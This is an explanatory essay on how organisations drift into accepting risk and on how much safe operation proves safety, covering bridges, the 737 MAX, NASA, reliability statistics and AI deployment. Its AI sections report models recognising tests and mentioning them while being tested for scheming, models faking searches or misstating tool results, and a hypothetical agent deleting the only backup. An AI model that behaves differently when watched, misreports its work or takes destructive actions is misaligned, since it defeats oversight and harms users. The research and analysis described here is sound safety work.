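Experience with heavier bridges misled the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Engineers had learned that the weight of a large suspension bridge helps keep its roadway steady, so they could use shallower beams to stiffen it. This worked on the George Washington Bridge in New York, which had a wide and very heavy deck. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet but was only 39 feet wide, and its designers gave it beams 8 feet deep. Four months after it opened, its deck twisted until it broke apart in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. The designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for the way wind could make such a light deck move.

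The failures in the table are 28 to 33 years apart, which the engineer Henry Petroski suggested is roughly the length of a professional generation. Engineers who inherit a type of bridge that works may not know which problems worried its developers, or why its proportions were once so cautious. Petroski expected another major failure around 2000. In June of that year, London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after opening because it swayed as crowds walked across it. But it did not collapse and nobody died, so counting it as the next failure makes the prediction much easier to satisfy.

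The regular spacing looks impressive. Suppose that the first and last failures are fixed in 1847 and 1970, and the three between them fall at random. The chance that no two neighbouring failures would be less than 28 years apart is

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ ≈ 0.0007

or about one in 1,400. However, this assumes that nobody chose which failures to include, and many other bridges fell during those 123 years. Somebody choosing three from a list of 20 would have 1,140 possible combinations. Even if all 20 had happened at random, on average 0.8 of those combinations would be as widely spaced as this one. Five dates are therefore poor evidence for a thirty-year cycle. The engineering explanation is stronger, because investigators could examine each bridge and identify the effect that its designers had neglected.

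### A changed aircraft presented as a familiar one

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge knew that it was unusually slender. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had less chance to notice what was new about the aircraft, because Boeing had reasons to emphasise how little had changed.

When Airbus announced a more efficient A320, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or put larger engines on the 737. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that changing the 737 was faster and cheaper, and let airlines avoid expensive simulator training. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

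The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added the nose-down software, MCAS, to compensate. Boeing first intended it for rare moments when the nose pointed up too steeply, then gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on the single sensor. Barkett and colleagues note that Boeing judged each change acceptable.

According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also argued to regulators that the success of MCAS on the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors, and its pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column. Pulling back had also stopped automatic nose-down movements on earlier 737s. On the MAX it did not stop MCAS, so experienced pilots had a habit that no longer worked. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, and pilots who already flew the 737 could qualify for the MAX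 with a short computer course.

In October 2018, the day before the first crash, MCAS repeatedly pushed the same aircraft's nose down on another flight. That crew switched off the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. Their report did not fully describe what had happened, and the next crew took off without knowing how the previous one had saved the aircraft.

Both deception and experience misled the regulators. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and decades of largely successful cooperation had made this arrangement seem safe.

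### Knowledge that fades

A total of flights or operating hours can only grow, but an organisation may lose much of what it learned from them. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated how quickly this happened in American shipyards that built standard cargo ships, called Liberty ships, during the Second World War. Instead of simply adding up every ship a yard had built, they let older experience count for less:

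K(t) = λ·K(t−1) + q(t)

*K* is the yard's stock of useful experience, *q* is the number of ships it builds that month, and *λ* is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If *λ* is 1, no experience is lost. The estimated value is about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that built nothing for a year would keep 0.75¹², or about 3%, of its experience.

Forgetting also limits the experience of an organisation that never stops working. If a yard builds *q* ships every month, its stock of experience levels off at *q*/(1−*λ*). When *λ* is 0.75, the stock equals only four months' output, even if the yard has been open for twenty years.

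Later research found slower forgetting. Peter Thompson re-examined the Liberty ships with better data and estimated a much smaller loss. Lanier Benkard's study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner implied that the company kept roughly 60% of its production experience after a year. The rate of forgetting probably varies a great deal between organisations. These studies measured the labour needed to build ships and aircraft, but knowledge that prevents rare accidents could fade faster because people seldom use it.

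NASA had a chance to preserve that kind of knowledge after Challenger. It recorded faults more systematically, brought astronauts into management and set up a new safety office. Seventeen years later, in February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. Foam from its fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier missions, and NASA had gradually accepted this, much as it had accepted the damaged O-rings.

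Vaughan observes in *System Effects* that people often attribute such repetition to forgetting. Attention to safety is intense after an accident, then daily work takes over and old habits return. She thinks nobody can tell how far this was true of NASA. The reforms made after Challenger could also fail without anyone forgetting the accident. Some were incomplete from the start, since the new office had no direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centres, who were funded by the programmes they were checking. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress later undermined other reforms.

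### Practical drift and high reliability

Everyday work can also move away from the rules without anyone deciding to change them. Scott Snook called this *practical drift*, the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure" (quoted in Williams and Yampolskiy). He studied a 1994 accident in which American fighters shot down two American army helicopters over Iraq. The air force and the army had developed different routines for radio frequencies and for entering the area. These routines worked while the helicopters and fighters had little to do with each other. When they met and needed to coordinate within minutes, the fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, and 26 people died.

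Drift is tempting because shortcuts save time every day, while the accidents they might cause are rare. Lyneis and Madnick (2009) simulate a related effect in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*. In their model of workplace safety, people feel threatened when incidents rise and follow the rules more closely, so a good safety record removes one reason to be careful. They treat this effect as weak and think management influences behavior more.

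Some organisations nevertheless seem to resist drift for many years. *High reliability theory* is an attempt to explain how they operate hazardous technologies for so long without major accidents. Researchers developed it by studying places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, keep backups for important parts and people, and let the staff closest to a problem make decisions. Shared goals and habits keep those separate decisions consistent.

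This appears to contradict Perrow, who thinks that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia tried to reconcile the two theories by considering when each one applies. In their account, as Williams and Yampolskiy summarise it, a well-run organisation starts with procedures that people follow and operators who understand the system. High reliability theory describes this period. Practical drift then slowly loosens the connections between parts of the organisation. This works until an emergency or unusual mission suddenly requires everyone to act closely together again. By then, people in each part no longer know what the others will do, the system has become too complex for them to understand, and the kind of accident Perrow describes can follow.

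They also point out that even if an accident is inevitable in theory, this makes no practical difference if it is expected only after the system has gone out of service.

Perrow rejected the reconciliation. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), Shrivastava and colleagues' reply to him, he argued that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has operated. This is hard to reconcile with his concession that experience can make a baffling interaction understandable, because a system could then become more complex again as its operators forget what they learned.

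A different weakness of the reconciliation is that a supporter can call an organisation highly reliable if it avoids accidents and say it must have drifted if it has one. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure the gap between procedure and practice before any accident and see whether wider gaps predict more accidents.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both normal accident theory and high reliability theory for using vague concepts and confusing reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its designers intended, but what they intended may be dangerous. MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it when it pushed the nose down in response to a sensor's false report of a steep climb.

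### Can AI developers drift without settled norms?

NASA and Boeing drifted from established standards. Barkett and colleagues argue that companies developing advanced AI are in a worse position because their technology has few such standards. Older industries developed safety norms over decades, often after accidents. AI companies write their safety rules while releasing their products, so whatever the industry currently does becomes the standard. A practice that would look reckless in a mature industry may look normal because nobody has established an alternative.

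One paper identifies four causes of drift in the histories of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and regulators who lose their independence. It then looks for the same causes in AI companies. Competition gives these companies reasons to hurry. Each model they release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter rules for the next one. Safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that their employers put products ahead of safety. The companies also largely write and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them.

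The lack of settled norms makes the argument more worrying but also harder to test. NASA's engineers had originally expected no damage to the O-rings, so Vaughan could show that the agency had drifted by tracing each departure from that expectation. If an AI company never wrote down what it expected, nobody can measure how far it has drifted. Kroll and colleagues argue that established safety science still applies to AI despite its novelty, which suggests that companies could borrow many of their norms from older industries.

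Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. Other organisations may have faced the same pressures and corrected themselves, or had the same bad habits and avoided an accident by luck. A 2023 review they cite found evidence of normalisation in all five industries it covered, but that doesn't show how much normalisation raises the risk of an accident.

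The paper admits it has no direct proof that AI companies are normalising deviance. A company that changes its safety policy may be lowering its standards or may have learned that an old rule did not work. AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although the paper argues that awareness alone will not protect them.

Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from drift by comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. Changes should follow new evidence about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitors' releases and make the rules more permissive if they are drifting. The comparison could be difficult, because a company may receive new evidence and face a rival's release in the same month. A looser rule may also be justified if the evidence shows that the old one was unnecessary. Researchers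 would need to know what the company knew when it made the change, and the published policies may not include that.

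## How much trouble-free operation shows that a new system is safe?

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had launched the space shuttle 24 times without losing one. A record like this is evidence of safety, and engineers can calculate how strong it is. It is usually weaker than people expect, because a system that fails rarely will often get through a long trial by luck.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

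(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, after *n* uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but if it were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* uses without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The space shuttle's first 24 launches were safe, which gives a bound of 3/24, so they could not rule out a loss rate of about one in eight launches.

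The same calculation applies to an AI *agent*, a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. If a company runs a new agent 10,000 times without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million runs a day, that is up to 300 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the company would need three million runs without a failure.

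These figures hold only if the company's reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, 10,000 runs with no detected failures are consistent with 600 failures a day.

People deciding whether to release a system often want to know how likely the next stretch of use is to be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for someone who knows only that a program has run for a time *t_0* without failing:

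P(no failure in the next t) = t_0 / (t_0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For 95% confidence, the period we predict will be failure-free can be only 1/19 as long as the one already observed. So 10,000 agent runs without a failure would justify 95% confidence in about the next 526, which would take 45 seconds at a million runs a day. People can dispute this way of representing ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that no reasonable alternative would make a large difference.

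### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

The billion-hour standard for an airliner's most critical systems is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if a system met this standard, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. But by their formula, someone with no other evidence would have to see the system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

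Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

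Failure rates fall as engineers find and fix faults, but too slowly to solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took test data from a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first bug fix and the sixth. They assumed that each further fix would cut the failure rate by the same proportion. On that assumption, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

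Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so several teams tend to mishandle the same ones.

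Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to automated cars. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers (cited in Strigini, 2021). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Crashes that injure people are much more common than fatal ones, so Waymo's 56.7 million miles provide better evidence about injuries than about deaths.

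In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later rejected some readers' belief that they had set one numerical limit for all software. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But the longer the tests, the more it matters that the simulation is realistic and that the program checking the answers can be trusted.

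### Adding what people knew beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. A manufacturer also knows how engineers designed the car, how it did in simulation and how similar cars have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the driving record. Analysts state how likely they think various failure rates are, then revise those probabilities as evidence comes in.

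Strong prior evidence can greatly shorten a trial. If engineers were already 90% confident that their cars were a hundred times safer than the target, they would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). That is still a lot of driving, and the engineers would need good reasons for their confidence.

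Even a small doubt about the prior evidence can outweigh everything else. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety analysis that puts the chance of an accident at one in ten million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred, the overall risk is

0.9 × 10^(−7) + 0.1 × 10^(−2) ≈ 10^(−3)

or about one in a thousand, which is ten thousand times worse than the analysis claimed. Such doubts are reasonable. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly a safety assessment can be wrong.

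Safe operation can remove much of this doubt. A system that fails once in a hundred missions would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 without an accident. In Strigini's example, 500 accident-free missions would therefore cut the overall risk to about seven in a million. But they would help little if the true rate might instead be one in 10,000, because a system that fails that often would usually complete 500 missions too.

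### Bootstrapped confidence

Developers often use a new system on a small scale first, and expand its use if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this *bootstrapping* confidence. A little confidence justifies limited use, which provides evidence for wider use. Their method for working out how large each step can safely be doesn't require engineers to guess the failure rate of a faulty system.

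In the simplest version, engineers state only the probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Suppose it has completed *T* uses safely and they are considering another *kT*. If a faulty system would fail with probability *q* per use, then the chance that it would have survived so far is x = (1 − q)^T. The probability that the next *kT* uses will also be safe is

(P + (1 − P)·x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)·x)

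Nobody knows *q*, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that makes this probability lowest. That is an intermediate value, because a fault that often causes failures would have caused one already, while a fault that very rarely does probably won't cause one in the next period either. If *P* is 0.9 and the next period is five times as long as the last, the lowest possible probability is about 0.94.

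The table below, adapted from theirs, gives the prior confidence that engineers would need for steps of different sizes.

| Length of next period, compared with safe use so far | Needed for 90% confidence of no accident | Needed for 95% | Needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twenty-fifth | 1% | 7% | 53% |
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
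| Ten times | 86% | 93% | 99% |

Engineers need little prior confidence to take a small step, but to take a very large one they must already be nearly as confident as they hope to become, because the safe use so far adds hardly anything to their confidence.

Bishop and colleagues apply this to a cautious test of self-driving cars. Engineers who have 80% prior confidence and want 90% confidence of no accident at each step can plan for three times as much driving as they have already completed. One car drives for a month, three cars drive for the next month, and nine for the month after. By then the cars have driven 13 car-months, which justifies another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

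Total use can accumulate much faster when a fleet is growing. In another of their examples, a company runs five vehicles safely for two years, or 120 vehicle-months. With the prior confidence they assume, this record justifies another 600 vehicle-months, enough for five vehicles to run for ten years. But if the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up those 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year would extend this to about 15 months.

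The method assumes that the chance of an accident per use stays the same, so neither the vehicle nor its conditions of use can change. Earlier trips must also be representative of later ones. A summer of safe driving is poor evidence about winter, and one test car can't visit every region where a large fleet will drive. Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions suit a driverless truck in a mine much better than a car that millions of people will drive anywhere.

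The method also stops working once the system causes an accident, because the accident proves that the system has a dangerous fault and *P* drops to zero. This is sensible early on, when an accident would be cause for serious concern. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and its operators will then need different statistics.

A machine learning system is also too complex for anyone to believe it is free of faults. Engineers can instead claim that its failure rate is probably below some very low figure. But in Bishop and colleagues' calculation, no amount of safe operation would then let them conclude that the rate was even lower without other evidence. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) nevertheless proposes similar calculations for systems built on neural networks, with operators relaxing restrictions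 on a system as confidence in it grows.

### Where the sums fail for AI

Most of these assumptions don't hold for chatbots and AI agents. First, developers keep replacing the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) covers four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series that came out within about seven months. A clean record for one model is useful evidence about the next only if there is enough *carry-over*, meaning experience with the old version that remains valid for the new one.

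If a model completes a million runs without a serious failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 in a million. A 1% chance that an update has introduced a fault that causes a serious failure once in a hundred runs adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 per run, over thirty times the old bound. Bishop and colleagues would let engineers keep using the old evidence if they could show that the change had not made the system less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for doing this with self-driving cars. But Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to machine learning systems may make the failure rate rise and fall instead of steadily reducing it.

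Conditions also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. They can't attribute all of this variation to users, because OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during that time. One could estimate the failure rate separately for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for machine learning components in safety-relevant systems. But each situation would then have fewer trials, so the rule of three would give a higher upper bound on its failure rate.

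A long record of innocent use provides very little evidence about attacks. The rule of three assumes that tests are a fair sample of later use, but a person who wants to misuse a model may try thousands of unusual requests until one works, then use it repeatedly or post it online. A fault that ordinary users might trigger once in a billion conversations could become common within days of someone finding it.

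Copies of a model also share the same faults, so their runs are not independent. If a company tests an agent by running 100 tasks 100 times each, it has 10,000 runs but perhaps only about 100 separate trials of whether the agent can handle a new task safely. The bound would then be 3%, not 0.03%. Shared faults can also make failures come in bursts. An average of 300 a day could mean several months with few failures, then tens of thousands on the day a popular website changes its layout. A second copy of the model may not help much in checking the first, since both may make the same mistake on the same hard input, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

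Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seems to have recognised the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model acts differently in one. But in some tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, it mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in up to 27% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If this awareness changes how the model behaves, even a million tests without a failure could be misleading.

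### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, introduced a method that addresses some of these problems. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call it Deployment Simulation. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another AI model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about search results. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast for real use. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

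They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They first checked whether it could predict if each kind of banned content would become more or less common with the next model. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases, while OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right in 54%.

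The percentages come from a small sample of 13 predictions, of which the simulation got 12 right and the standard tests 7. Three of the standard tests' six misses were ties, where the tests predicted no change because they had not detected extremist content in either the old model or the new one. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the standard tests seven. The simulation probably does predict the direction of change better, but partly because it can measure problems that the standard tests missed altogether.

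Its estimates of how often misbehaviour would happen were less accurate. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The table below gives five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
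| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate. The last was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted that the rate would fall, when it actually more than tripled. The researchers had improved their method after GPT-5.4 came out, but they finalized these forecasts before looking at the data used to check them.

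They also compared the simulation's forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. When the rate actually changed, it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between their replay system and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that with a perfect copy, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since corrected what they think was the main difference, so forecasts for later models can test this explanation.

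The method seems to make tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 showed signs of noticing a test at similar rates in replayed and real conversations, and the rates never differed by more than a factor of 2.6. The researchers found that their automated search for new problems would have caught the fake searches before GPT-5.1 was released. But the fake searches were the only significant new problem they knew of in that series, and they were fairly common.

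Rare failures remain very hard to find. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The researchers checked roughly 700,000 real conversations for GPT-5.4, but could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 29 per million replies. The rule of three would put the bound at about 4 per million, but they assumed that their search might miss a problem that appeared fewer than ten times. They suggest replaying more of the conversations most likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimates for that selection.

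Failures that develop over a long time are also difficult to catch, because the new model writes only one reply. The simulation can't show how a user would respond to the new model over the following weeks, or how an agent's early mistake might cause damage forty steps later. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several replies in early experiments, but the main study used ordinary chats and left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

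Agents create a further difficulty, because testing an unreleased model on real systems could cause the harm researchers are trying to predict. The researchers therefore used another AI model to imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When this model had access to the original session, the code and earlier tool responses, an AI judge could no longer reliably tell its imitation from the real thing. That is encouraging, but realistic sessions don't guarantee accurate forecasts, and the paper gives no figures from after the release of the next model, GPT-5.5, to check its forecasts against.

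Companies that use AI agents face the same problem. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents in simulated conversations. The bank can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and the tests have caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers. However, the tools that change anything return made-up responses, so the tests can't show what the agent's actions would do to the bank's real systems. Even if all 100 conversations go well, the failure rate could still be 3%.

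Also, old conversations contain only what people asked the old model to do. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, many users will start asking for it only after release, so a replay will include few of those requests no matter how many conversations the researchers use.

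## Do people supervise AI systems better as they gain experience?

People change how they use an AI system as they get to know it, even if the system stays the same. They learn what it does well and how to word requests, and they decide when they can stop checking its work. Practice could therefore improve their results without making them safer. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to speed up a website, and it does, but it also deletes the only backup of the customer records. The user got the faster website but failed to supervise the agent. Most of the evidence is about success at the task, which is easier to measure than supervision.

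### Do experienced users get better results?

For *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026. Customers who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer ones to have a successful conversation. The two groups might have been asking for different things, so Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as analysing a company's finances, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also allowed for the model, the type of use and the user's country.

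A gap of this size could appear even if nobody learned anything. Suppose that half of all new users succeed in 50% of their conversations and the other half in 80%, and that neither group improves. New users then average 65%. If half of the less successful group gives up within six months, the people who remain average 70%. Anthropic compared different people in the same week instead of following anyone over time, so it couldn't see the customers who had left. It acknowledges this problem and the possibility that its earliest customers were more technical from the start.

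Claude also decided which conversations had succeeded. An experienced user may state the goal more clearly, which would make success easier for Claude to recognise. A conversation could also count as a success when Claude gave a wrong answer that neither it nor the user noticed, even though a good supervisor would have caught the mistake.

Following the same people for a year would solve some of these problems but add another, because the models keep improving. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a pilot in which people tried to make a piece of software run faster. According to *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Someone who switched models halfway through the year could easily mistake the model's improvement for their own.

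Knowing the subject seems to help too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude rated how well each user understood the task. Users it rated as novices succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others.

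This rating may be partly circular. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, and a session that goes badly could make an expert look like a novice. The experts also had more to check, because each of their instructions typically led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

### Users who misjudge their own results

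People can learn from their results only if they can tell how good the results are. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 real tasks from those projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

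These programmers were reasonably good at judging time. Their forecasts for the tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. They could see how long each task took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it, so ordinary practice gave them little chance to correct their belief. METR also gave them basic training in Cursor, the code editor most of them used for AI, and found no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

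The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today, because it used models from early 2025 and large projects that the participants knew extremely well. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, although neither result ruled out no effect. Some enthusiastic users refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The true saving is therefore probably larger, but METR considers the data "only very weak evidence" of how large.

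Users' own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have overcorrected.

None of this measures whether users catch dangerous mistakes. But if people can misjudge how long their own work takes, they could also misjudge how well they supervise an agent, especially since a mistake they miss may not cause trouble for months.

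### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more directly about supervision. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

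Anthropic thinks that users direct their attention better as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong.

Growing complacency could explain the same figures. Users may approve everything because nothing has gone wrong yet, which is how the normalisation of deviance begins. When they do interrupt, it may have little to do with safety. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

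Experienced users' turns may also be longer. If they last twice as long as beginners' turns, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions than beginners make for the same amount of work.

The most experienced users in the study were also unusually heavy users. The automatic approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

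Interruption rates can't establish whether people supervise AI systems better with experience, because they don't show which mistakes users missed. Two people might each supervise 100 turns, ten of which contain a serious mistake, and interrupt nine times. One might stop eight of the ten mistakes, while the other stops only one and uses the remaining eight interruptions to hurry Claude along. Both would have a 9% interruption rate in Anthropic's data.

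To distinguish users who are learning where to look from those who are becoming complacent, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful and what share of them each person stopped. They could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions, then test the same people again after several months of use, on tasks of similar difficulty. Users who are learning should catch a larger share of the planted actions, even while they approve more of the routine ones automatically, and users who are becoming complacent should catch a smaller share.

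### A planted dangerous command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

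The decline fits *approval fatigue*, in which someone who has to approve one request after another stops reading them. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment.

Anthropic doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to insert the command. A tester who clicks through requests quickly will reach the fiftieth sooner, so the later results may come from less careful people. The experiment also covers experience only within a single session, so it can't show whether someone who has used an agent for a year would do better than a beginner.

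Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the user's approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It therefore had an interest in showing that people perform badly. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

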